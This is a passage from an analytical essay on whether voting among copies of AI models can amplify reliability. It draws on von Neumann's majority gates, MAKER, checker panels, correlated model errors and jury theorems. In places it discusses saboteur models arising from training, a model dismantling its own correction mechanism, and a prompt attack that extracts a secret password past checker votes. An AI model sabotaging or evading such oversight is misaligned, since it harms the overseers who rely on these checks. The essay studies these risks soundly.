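A rival theory from Hu and colleagues is more favourable to discussion. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) summarizes it as saying that if one of the agents' answers fits the truth strongly, the agents should, on average, do better in the next round than they would have without that answer. In this theory, agents respond to how well an answer fits the truth, whereas in the other they respond to how many peers hold an opinion. Both theories could be right, about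 different agents or different questions.

Experiments so far favour the less hopeful theory. *Minority Sentinel* reports that models that debate are not significantly more accurate than models that answer alone, once researchers control for how the answers are combined. According to the paper, the hard part is picking out the right answer when the models disagree. Christiano's scheme also depends on this ability, whether or not the agents talk first.

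These results don't settle whether discussion is worthwhile in his setting. Debate can improve accuracy on questions with one right answer, but such questions can't test whether agents with different good plans would converge on one of them. Agreeing on a plan may be the more important use of discussion for a group that has to build a bridge.

### Learning from approval

Christiano's scheme is most clearly needed when the fast model in iterated amplification learns by imitation, because it then copies the slow system's failures too. He notes that reinforcement learning already provides some protection. With this method, the fast model tries actions and an overseer scores them according to whether it approves.

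Suppose the overseer scores actions from 0 to 1. On a random 1% of occasions it is malicious, and gives a catastrophic action 1 and everything else 0. The rest of the time it gives the catastrophic action 0 and a decent action 0.8. The catastrophic action then scores 0.01 on average and the decent action about 0.79, so a model that maximizes its average score will choose the decent action every time.

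This works because the overseer's rare failures can shift any average by at most 0.01. Two actions whose honest scores differ by less than about that much could still end up in the wrong order, but a catastrophic action should score much further below a decent one. The failures must be random, because averaging can't correct for an input that misleads the overseer every time.

Christiano thought a vote might still be necessary even when failures are random. In practice, reinforcement learning isn't certain to find the best action, so the model may sometimes make a bad decision for reasons unrelated to the overseer. Capability amplification would then combine many such decisions, increasing the total risk.

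## How low the starting error must be, and what correction costs

Christiano planned to alternate capability amplification with reliability amplification. This only helps if reliability amplification can remove the errors that capability amplification introduces without also removing the added capability. Computer engineers faced a similar problem in the 1950s, because the parts that corrected errors also made errors.

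### Unreliable parts that check each other

In 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable machine from undependable components. His lectures, *Probabilistic Logics*, use a component called a majority gate, which takes three yes-or-no signals and outputs the value that at least two share. With probability ε, the gate malfunctions and outputs the opposite value.

Suppose three copies of a calculation feed into one gate, and each copy is independently wrong with probability η.

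1. At least two of the three copies are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. Call this Θ.
2. The gate's output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate malfunctions.
3. The new error is therefore (1−ε)Θ + ε(1−Θ), which equals ε + (1−2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Three such outputs can feed another gate, and so on. If gates malfunction 1% of the time, an initial error of 10% falls to 3.7%, then 1.4%, and settles at 1.03%. If they malfunction 20% of the time, the same initial error rises to 22%, then 27%, and approaches 50%, where the output is no better than chance.

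The dividing line is at ε = 1/6. To see why, suppose each copy is right 51% of the time. A perfect gate would raise this to about 51.5%, multiplying the advantage over guessing by 1.5. The gate's own malfunctions multiply the advantage by 1−2ε. The advantage grows only if 1.5 × (1−2ε) is more than 1, which requires ε to be below 1/6. In that case the error settles at ½(1 − √((1−6ε)/(1−2ε))):

| Gate's own error (ε) | Error after many rounds of voting |
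|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 16% | 38% |
| 16.7% or more | 50% |

The final error is never below ε, because the last gate can always malfunction.

A machine that does more than preserve one value needs gates with a lower error rate than this. When a gate's inputs are supposed to differ, a single wrong input can change the result, so errors add up instead of cancelling. Von Neumann's full construction therefore required ε to be below 0.73%. He thought a better design could raise that limit, but not above 1/6. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, credit Hajek and Weller with proving in 1991 that 1/6 is the exact limit for circuits of three-input gates in which each gate feeds only one other. Evans and Schulman extended the result to gates with more inputs, finding a limit of about 23% for five-input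 gates.

Correction could also require an impractical number of components. Von Neumann's first design tripled the number of gates for every step in the calculation, so 160 steps in a row would multiply the number of gates by about 2 × 10^76, a factor he put at somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe. His second design carried each signal on a bundle of wires and regularly restored agreement within the bundle. With gates that failed 0.5% of the time, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. That was still impractical, but making the bundles 25% larger would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable. According to Gacs and Reif (1988), von Neumann's reliable version of a circuit with n perfect components needs a number of components proportional to n log n.

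AI systems have an advantage here because ordinary software can count their votes almost perfectly. The gate's ε is then practically zero, and on a yes-or-no question the voters only need to be right more than half the time. But software can't easily tell whether two differently worded plans are equivalent. If a model has to judge that, its mistakes again limit how low the error can go.

Von Neumann also made the simplifying assumption that malfunctions are independent. He admitted that letting them depend on each other and on the state of the machine would be "a good deal more realistic".

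### When alternating the two steps makes progress

Christiano's condition for making progress uses four quantities:

- Δ′ is the capability gained in one capability step.
- R′ is the factor by which that step multiplies the error.
- Δ is the capability lost in one reliability step.
- R is the factor by which that step divides the error.

Alternation can increase both capability and reliability if

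Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability given up, and the right side is the capability lost in restoring that unit. Logarithms appear because errors multiply from step to step, while capability is assumed to add.

Suppose a capability step gains 2 units and multiplies the error by 10, while a reliability step loses 1 unit and divides the error by 100. With base-10 logarithms, the left side is 2/1 = 2 and the right side is 1/2, so the condition holds. One step of each kind gains 1 unit of capability and cuts the error to a tenth. Two capability steps for every reliability step would gain 3 units and leave the error unchanged.

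R may depend on how low the error already is. In the best case, two good agents always recognize a bad proposal, and a vote among three reduces the error from ε to about 3ε². With the other numbers from the example unchanged, a capability step raises the error to 10ε, and the vote then reduces it to 3 × (10ε)², or 300ε². The error is lower after the round than before it if ε is below 1/300. For example, an agent that fails once in 10,000 tries becomes more capable and fails only three times in a million, but if it starts with a 1% failure rate, that rate rises to 3%.

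A vote that reduces capability more lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it. If the vote reduced capability by 5 units, three capability steps would more than make up for the loss. Those steps would multiply the error by 1,000, and the vote would then bring it to 3,000,000ε², which is less than ε if ε is below one in three million. The same reasoning applies to any fixed loss of capability, so Christiano considered this kind of reduction almost guaranteed to suffice when the starting error is small enough.

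He thought it more likely that good agents would sometimes be fooled, in which case a vote only divides the error by a constant. In the model of three agents from the previous section, if each good agent falls for a bad proposal 10% of the time, R is about 4.8 for small errors. Undoing a tenfold increase in error then takes about one and a half votes, which lowers capability by 1.5 units. That is less than the gain of 2, so the system makes progress. If good agents are fooled 25% of the time, R is about 1.8, and undoing the same increase takes four votes and lowers capability by 4 units, which is more than the gain. Starting with a more reliable agent doesn't help, because R stays the same however small ε is.

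Christiano called his condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". It is also hard to check, because it requires a scale on which gains and losses of capability can be added together. Errors from the human in the loop and from the training procedure also set lower limits on the overall error, which no amount of alternation can reduce.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates error correction with language models on a task in which good answers match exactly, which avoids most of these difficulties. The paper tests a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, language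 models that wrote out the whole solution could usually manage only five or six disks, which need no more than 63 moves.

MAKER uses a separate call for each move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position. It returns the next move and the resulting position. The call includes no other history, so a long record of earlier reasoning can't cause confusion.

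Several calls answer the same question, and voting continues until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. For every sequence of votes that the right answer wins, there is a mirror image that the wrong answer wins, with right and wrong votes swapped. The winning side always has k more votes than the losing side, so the first sequence is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The right answer therefore wins with probability

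1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)^k).

Raising this to the power s gives the probability of completing s steps without an error. To complete them all with probability t, the required lead is

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1−p)/p), rounded up.

For a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives:

| Accuracy of one call | Lead required (k) | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
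| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 51% | 421 | about 21,000 |

For a task of s steps, the lead in votes that an answer needs to win each step grows in proportion to ln s. The total number of votes therefore grows as s ln s, much like the size of von Neumann's reliable circuits. At 99% accuracy per step, a task of a billion steps would need a lead of only 6. Error falls exponentially as the required lead increases, just as the Chernoff bound shows it does when a fixed number of votes is made larger.

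This requires small steps. If each call had to make 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one call in 23,000 would get every move right. Votes would hardly ever match, and the whole task would cost well over 10,000 times as much.

MAKER also discards suspicious answers before they count as votes. Meyerson and colleagues found that the model had often become confused when it gave a long answer. Answers of more than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. The system threw out answers that exceeded 750 tokens or didn't follow the required format. It didn't try to repair bad formatting, because badly formatted answers were often badly reasoned too.

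For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that answers without extended reasoning. They chose it because they calculated that the run would cost much less than with the other proprietary models they tested, including more accurate ones. With k set to 3, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as expected from the theory.

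Reliability amplification works for tasks like this one, even if the rare errors are deliberate. The formula already assumes that all wrong votes agree, so a call that turned malicious at random once in 1,000 times would do no more damage than one that made mistakes that often.

But the Towers of Hanoi is an unusually convenient task. The prompt supplied a strategy under which each step has one right answer, so software can count identical replies and the agents never have to agree on a plan. Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing whether models can carry out clear instructions, and they leave the harder problem of finding a strategy to future work. They also took the division into steps as given.

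Even here, the errors weren't fully independent. In an early check, two runs over the same 10,000 steps had no errors in common. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on at most one or two of the full million steps. The actual number was much higher when the system accepted long answers, and higher still when it repaired bad formatting. Discarding suspicious answers removed some, but not all, of these double errors.

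Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some calls read one list backwards, treated disk 14 as the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. Meyerson and colleagues print two wrong answers that both make this illegal move but write down the resulting position differently. The system counted them as separate answers, which split the wrong votes by luck.

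The right answer was still the most popular one at that step, and its lead grew when Meyerson and colleagues drew extra votes. If the model had given the right answer only 40% of the time and a single wrong answer otherwise, the run would have failed at that step with probability 77%. Raising k to 10 would have increased that to 98%. One such step in a million is enough to make the whole task fail, however reliable the other steps are.

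### Less tidy tasks

As a first step beyond giving the models a strategy, Meyerson and colleagues built a version of MAKER that multiplies large numbers. Some calls propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and others solve the pieces or choose between ways of combining them. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every test pair of five-digit numbers and 95% of the six-digit pairs. This version is closer to Christiano's scheme because models judge one another's proposals, but each multiplication problem still has one right answer.

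Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same kind of voting on a puzzle that is much shorter but less uniform. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers have to change places along a row with one empty cell. GPT-5.2 had these success rates:

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One call per move | With voting (k = 3) | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
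| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Voting was extremely effective at 14 and 16 checkers and useless at 15 and 17. The difference came from individual moves rather than the overall length of the task. Most moves were easy, but the model got a few wrong more than half the time, typically because it miscounted a long row of identical checkers. When a puzzle contained such a move, voting selected the wrong position. Pushkin and Abbé didn't include MAKER's filter for suspicious answers, and doubted that it would catch errors the model makes with confidence.

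Lookahead fixed much of the problem. When the first votes disagreed, the system asked for the next eight moves instead of one, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. This helped because the model often got a hard move right when it reached that move from an earlier position. Lookahead used nearly six times as many tokens as plain voting at 15 checkers and about 21 times as many at 17.

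*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports an experiment in which 30 AI workers attempted 55 coding tasks. On 23 of the tasks, at least half the workers failed, so a majority vote fails on 42% of the tasks, counting ties as failures. On at least one task, all 30 workers failed.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) offers a theory like von Neumann's, in which repeated checking reduces the error of a network of agents towards a floor. MAKER fits the theory's general structure, though not its exact mechanism. Open discussion between models doesn't fit, because their messages are "soft, persuasive, and sometimes confidently wrong". Christiano's agents would also exchange messages of this kind.

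### Rejecting what too few checkers approve

Counting identical answers doesn't work for a letter or an essay. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026), Watts and Sokol instead have models vote on whether a single output is acceptable. One call, the generator, writes a response. Then n other calls, the checkers, each approve or reject it without seeing the others' votes. If fewer than k approve, the generator writes a new response.

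Let b be the share of the generator's responses that are bad, and let P_b and P_g be the chances that a bad and a good response get past the checkers. The share of accepted responses that are bad is then

b·P_b / (b·P_b + (1−b)·P_g).

In their first test, Watts and Sokol gave GPT-4o-mini a mathematics problem that it nearly always solved, then told it that the answer was wrong and suggested another. It gave a wrong answer 62% of the time after this pushback. A single checker approved 73% of the right answers and 21% of the wrong ones. With six checkers, and three approvals needed, about 95% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones should get through, which brings the failure rate down to about 15%. The observed rate was 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of using no checkers. (Watts and Sokol give the threshold as four approvals, but their predictions match three.)

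Their second test used a customer-service bot with a secret password. One attack prompt made GPT-3.5-turbo reveal the password in 11 of 50 attempts (22%). With checkers, 32 of 1,000 accepted replies (3.2%) revealed it. They had estimated this failure rate in two ways, at 2.2% and 4.2%.

Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can be made arbitrarily low if the response checkers are most likely to approve is safe. Suppose checkers approve some safe response 90% of the time and no unsafe response more than 80% of the time, and a response passes if at least 85% of checkers approve it. As the number of checkers grows, the share who approve any response gets closer to its true approval rate, so the safe response nearly always passes and unsafe ones almost never do. The failure rate then falls exponentially as the number of AI calls rises. The generator can be wrong most of the time, as long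 as it produces a well-approved safe response often enough for one to be found in a practical number of attempts.

If the output checkers are most likely to approve is unsafe, stricter checking eventually increases the share of accepted responses that are unsafe. Suppose checkers approve ordinary good responses 90% of the time, but one response in a million is bad and so convincing that they approve it 99% of the time. Each additional required approval multiplies the ratio of bad to good accepted responses by 1.1. If 145 checkers must all approve, about half of the accepted responses are bad.

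Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee their condition holds when the number of possible responses is enormous, which makes their most striking projections hard to trust. They sampled 100 responses in the first test and 50 in the second, and estimated from these that failure rates of one in a trillion are achievable at about 109 and 160 times the cost of using no checkers. Samples that small are unlikely to include a bad response that appears once in 1,000 attempts, let alone once in a million, and a single convincing bad response would invalidate the estimate.

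An attacker could also search for such a response. The password test used one fixed prompt, which Watts and Sokol chose because it fooled the generator. The checkers read that prompt too, so a better attack would try to fool both the generator and the checkers.

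## Identical copies: why a vote cannot remove an error tied to the input

If an AI model answers the same question three times, making fresh random choices each time, its errors on that question are independent. A wrong answer on the first run doesn't make a wrong answer on the second more likely. But some questions are harder than others, and all three runs get the same question, so across many questions the errors tend to occur together.

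### The chance that two calls both fail

Write q(x) for the chance that one call fails on input x. For a given x, two calls both fail with probability q(x)². For an input drawn at random, the chance that both fail is the average of q(x)², which by the definition of variance is

E[q²] = (E q)² + Var(q).

Here E q is the average failure rate, so (E q)² is the probability that two calls would both fail if their failures were independent. Var(q) measures how much the failure rate varies from input to input. It is zero only if practically every input has the same failure rate. Otherwise it is positive, and two calls fail together more often than independent failures would.

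This formula comes from work on critical software such as flight control. Engineers hoped to make programs safer by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written independently need not fail independently. In their model, q(x) was the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x.

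They illustrated the point with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time. Both land tails 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected from independent coins, only because both tosses depend on the same condition.

### Four agents with the same average

On input x, a vote among three fails with probability 3q(x)² − 2q(x)³. Each agent below fails 1% of the time on average, and the questions are yes-or-no:

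| When the agent fails | Two calls both fail | Vote of 3 fails | Vote of 101 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time on every input | 0.01% | 0.03% | almost never |
| 10% of the time on one input in 10 | 0.1% | 0.28% | almost never |
| 60% of the time on one input in 60 | 0.6% | 1.08% | 1.63% |
| Every time on one input in 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

These agents all have the same average failure rate, but voting removes almost all failures in two of them, makes no difference in one and increases failures in another.

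A majority vote can remove errors even when failures are correlated. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time on one input in ten and never on the others. Two calls on the same input then fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent, but 101 votes still remove practically all the errors. Adding votes reduces errors on an input only if q(x) is below one half. As the number of votes grows, the overall failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which a single call fails more than half the time. That share is one in 60 for the agent that voting makes worse. This agent has a smaller Var(q) than the one that always fails on one input in 100, so the variance alone can't predict how well a vote will do.

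Even when voting reduces failures, assuming that programs fail independently can greatly overstate the reduction. Eckhardt and Lee imagined a population of programs with an average failure rate of about 0.02%, in which no input caused more than 10% of the programs to fail. A vote among five would cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, while the formula for independent failures gives a factor of more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 programs, rather than the five needed if failures were independent.

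An attacker makes the average irrelevant by choosing an input with a high q(x). If a single call fails on that input 60% of the time, a vote of three fails 65% of the time and a vote of 101 fails 98% of the time. The vote also doesn't make such inputs harder to find, since one random input in 60 still works for the attacker. The extra calls therefore add no security by Christiano's measure, which is the difficulty of finding a bad input. They would help if q(x) were at most 10% on every input, because a vote of three would then fail at most 2.8% of the time on any input the attacker chose.

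### The objection to Christiano's scheme

Commenters on Christiano's post on reliability amplification raised this problem. One objected that the scheme relies on independent results, and that three identical agents can't be usefully combined. Another observed that the scheme seems to work only if the chance of failure is small on any given input.

Christiano agreed that he was assuming this, and pointed to his requirement that a benign policy be benign on every input. This is a fair reply, but the requirement narrows the problem without making the vote stronger. He in effect conceded this limit later, with his example of ten copies of himself hearing the same argument for sabotage.

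The second commenter was left puzzled about where an agent's small chance of failure comes from if the agent is benign on every input. Rohin Shah wrote in his AI alignment newsletter that he was also confused about reliability amplification, so he gave no opinion on security amplification.

Failures can come from the random choices a model makes while it writes, which may turn out badly on one run and well on the next. Voting among several runs helps with these. Failures can also come from training. Suppose one training run in a hundred produces a saboteur, and nobody can tell which. Three copies of one trained model are then either all honest or all saboteurs, so their vote still fails 1% of the time. Christiano's definition draws each agent separately, which here would mean training three models. The failure rate would then fall to 0.03% if good agents always recognized each other and the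 three training runs went wrong independently, but separately trained models often share mistakes.

In a 2018 discussion, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the problem begins before any models are combined. He expected that a model trained to imitate human thinking would mostly match it, but with "weird squiggles", departures from the intended behaviour on inputs that look ordinary. He compared these to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often slightly, so that a model gets them wrong. He didn't think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove the squiggles, and he doubted that Christiano could build a large, faithful system from parts that started out full of them.

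A squiggle, in the notation above, is a small set of inputs on which q(x) is close to 1. Copies of one model all have the same squiggles, so adding more copies to the vote will not remove these errors. Squiggles can also do damage without an attacker because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, a powerful system searching for ways to reach its goals will generate unusual inputs for itself.

Christiano replied that he didn't know what Yudkowsky meant by squiggles. If a model performs badly on unfamiliar inputs, its developers can retrain it on those inputs. He granted that retraining isn't enough when a single failure can be irreversible, for example if the model dismantles the mechanism meant to correct it. In those cases, he hoped to train a model that stays well clear of catastrophic behaviour on every input. He also guessed that training on adversarial examples would probably work, given enough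 data and a large enough model.

So the two disagreed about whether training could remove the squiggles, but neither relied on a vote to do it. Another participant said explicitly that a vote can cope with a small, random share of bad decisions, but that an AI whose picture of the world is wrong is more likely to make many bad decisions together.

### Easy and hard questions

Language models show the same pattern. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, asked GPT-3.5 the same multiple-choice questions many times and took the most common answer. On one fact-checking question, a single call was right 67% of the time, so a large enough vote was always right. On another, a single call was right 34% of the time but gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, so a large enough vote was always wrong. Across 500 such questions, accuracy first rose and then fell as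 the number of calls grew from 2 to 1,000.

A mixture of easy and hard questions is enough to produce this rise and fall. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, of which 60% are easy (one call is right 85% of the time) and 40% are hard (one call is right 40% of the time):

| Calls per question | Share of questions the vote gets right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.0% |
| 3 | 70.4% |
| 5 | 71.1% |
| 7 | 70.9% |
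| 101 | 60.8% |
| No limit | 60.0% |

The first few votes mostly correct slips on easy questions. After that, few slips remain, and further votes mainly turn lucky successes on hard questions into failures.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even if it gets less than half. Errors scattered across different wrong answers therefore do less harm than errors that repeat the same one. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls this kind of voting a "mode amplifier" because it strengthens whichever answer is already most common.

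Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, used published records of repeated attempts to separate the two senses of independence. They found almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem, and the correlation came from differences in difficulty between problems. They conclude that a vote settles within a few dozen attempts. With more attempts, its accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right, and that accuracy can fall on the way, as in the table above. The chance that at least one attempt is right keeps rising, but this helps only if something can check the answers.

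Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with a single answer, voting lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the losses are often small. A question that the model gets right 10% of the time can lose at most 10 percentage points, while one that it gets right 40% of the time, with its wrong answers scattered, can gain up to 60.

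Agreement among the calls was not a reliable sign of a correct answer. On the questions where its answers agreed most, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right only 28.6% of the time, which was worse than on the questions where its answers agreed least. Bahuguna could not explain why agreement failed as a signal. Qwen's confidence in an answer didn't help either, because on any one question it was about as high when the answer was wrong as when it was right.

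Much stronger models now get far more of these questions right. But *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors where a model gives the same wrong answer every time stayed as common or became more common as models got larger. Four standard kinds of error detection all had clear trouble catching these errors.

### Longer reasoning and different wording

Developers can also use extra computing power to let one call reason for longer. The limit on voting doesn't apply here, because voting leaves q(x) unchanged, while longer reasoning may lower it by helping the model notice a trick or catch a mistake.

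*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same models with and without reasoning. The models were wrong less often when they reasoned, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. This held in all ten comparisons. Moving from one sample to eight appeared to help three times as much without reasoning as with it. None of the seven methods tested for giving extra weight to confident votes reliably beat a plain majority.

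*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in software engineering, where debugging can make separately written programs individually more reliable but possibly less diverse. The trade-off can still be worthwhile because, at least on ordinary questions, a single call that is right much more often is more useful than a vote that corrects many slips.

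Even if reasoning lowers the average error rate, it may not lower q(x) on the worst input an attacker can find. More time to think gives a model more chances to notice the flaws in a bad argument, but a sufficiently clever argument might become more convincing the longer the model considers it.

Another way to lower q(x) is to change what each copy reads. Shah describes an option in which an agent writes a subquestion in many different ways and picks one at random. Suppose an attack depends on the exact wording, and only one wording in ten triggers the failure. An agent that always used that wording would fail every time, but one that picks at random fails 10% of the time. A vote of three, each with its own random wording, fails 2.8% of the time. Random rewording makes the failure a matter of chance, so a vote can reduce it. But an argument that persuades the model in any wording would still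 persuade all three copies.

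## The jury theorem and correlated judgments

Copies of one model share its errors, so an obvious remedy is to fill the panel with different models. The mathematical case for large panels dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem about juries. It has two premises:

- **Independence.** Whether one juror is right says nothing about whether another is.
- **Competence.** Every juror is right with the same probability p, which is greater than 1/2.

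Under these premises, the accuracy of a majority vote increases as the jury grows and approaches 100%, provided the number of jurors is odd to avoid ties. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time with 3 jurors, about 75% with 11, and about 98% with 101.

The jury theorem uses the same mathematics as repeating a randomized algorithm, with a juror in place of each run. But the algorithm uses new random bits in each run, whereas jurors may all see the same misleading evidence.

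### Jurors who see the same evidence

A secret ballot keeps jurors from influencing one another's votes, but it doesn't make the votes independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, jurors hear the same witnesses, share many concepts, and may sit in the same hot room. If one juror gets the verdict wrong, the evidence was probably more misleading than usual, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

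In *Independent Opinions?* (2013), Dietrich and Spiekermann work out which kind of independence jurors could plausibly have. Competent jurors' votes are correlated because they all tend to follow the truth. Condorcet's theorem can allow for this by requiring only that votes are independent given the truth. But any other shared influence breaks that condition. If sunny weather makes jurors lenient, for example, then even when the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence of sunny weather, and so of other votes to acquit.

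One could restore independence by holding fixed everything the jurors share, including the weather and the evidence, but the competence premise then fails in some cases. Jurors are usually wrong when every witness lies. Doctors who all rely on one pregnancy test will usually be wrong if it gives a false negative, however many of them vote.

Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore replace the competence premise. In their model, each juror is right with probability p on an easy case and 1−p on a hard one. As the jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of cases that are easy. For example, if three quarters of cases are easy and p is 70%, each juror is still right 60% of the time overall, but a large jury does much worse than Condorcet's theorem predicts:

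| Jurors | Majority right if jurors are independent | Majority right if a quarter of cases are hard for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 64.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 71.1% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 75.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 75% |

A panel of three jurors does almost equally well in both columns, so good results from a small panel are weak evidence that a large one would be almost certain to be right.

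Pivato (2016), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, credits Krishna Ladha with showing in 1992 that a large jury is still almost certain to be right when votes are correlated, if the average correlation is small enough. Pivato extends this result to many other voting rules, provided that the average correlation becomes small as the group grows. That could happen if each voter is influenced by only a few neighbours. It fails if everyone relies on the same few sources, and Franz Dietrich and Christian List showed in 2004 that even a very large group is then no more reliable than those sources.

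Different AI models could resemble either group. Separate companies build them, but the companies train them on much of the same public text.

### How many votes a correlated panel is worth

One way to measure the loss is to calculate how many independent votes a panel is equivalent to. If each judge's result on each question is scored 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, φ is the average correlation between two judges' scores. It is 0 if their errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they always err together.

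The average of k independent votes has a variance of v/k, where v is the variance of one vote. Correlation increases this to v(1 + (k−1)φ)/k. A smaller panel of independent judges would have the same variance if its size were

k / (1 + (k−1)φ).

Nine judges with φ = 0.391 give 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128, or 2.18 effective votes. Five such judges give 1.95, and adding more can never raise the total above 1/φ, or 2.56.

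The effective number of votes measures how noisy a panel is, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. One agent from the previous section fails 60% of the time on one input in 60. Its calls have a correlation of about 0.6, so 101 of them are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes, but their majority fails more often than a single call does.

### How often models make the same mistakes

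Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the Hugging Face questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

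Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since a good multiple-choice question includes a tempting wrong answer. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. On questions that both models got wrong, models from the same company tended to agree more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

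Correlated errors are a problem when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlation affects a vote. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel of nine was worth 2.18 independent votes.

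Kohli then simulated judges who made the same kinds of mistakes individually but voted independently. Their majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real majority, a gap of 22 points. Allowing for some items being harder than others, as measured by disagreement among the human annotators, explained only about 7% of this gap. On two similar datasets, the gaps were 14 and 7.6 points.

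Agreement was also a much less reliable sign of correctness than it seemed. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for two models from OpenAI. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Established vote-weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse than a plain majority on another.

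Human panels did better, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but the comparison favours them. Kohli drew ten human labels per item from the annotators whose majority had defined the right answer. A mistake most people shared would therefore count as correct, while models that all read a sentence differently from people would count as sharing an error. This bias can't fully explain the models' poor result, because the nine models were still worth only 2.0 votes on another task, choosing the better of two replies, where the right answers were fixed.

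A forecasting experiment gave an even higher correlation, though the figure is harder to interpret. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. But Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (0 or 1) from the forecast. On this measure, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of exactly 1, because the outcome alone would determine both errors.

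### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, argues that researchers should measure a group's co-failure rate, β, rather than the average correlation between pairs of models. β is the share of questions on which every member is wrong. Any method that picks one of the members' answers will be wrong on those questions, so its accuracy can't exceed 1−β. This limit applies to majority votes and to routers, programs that send each question to the model predicted to do best.

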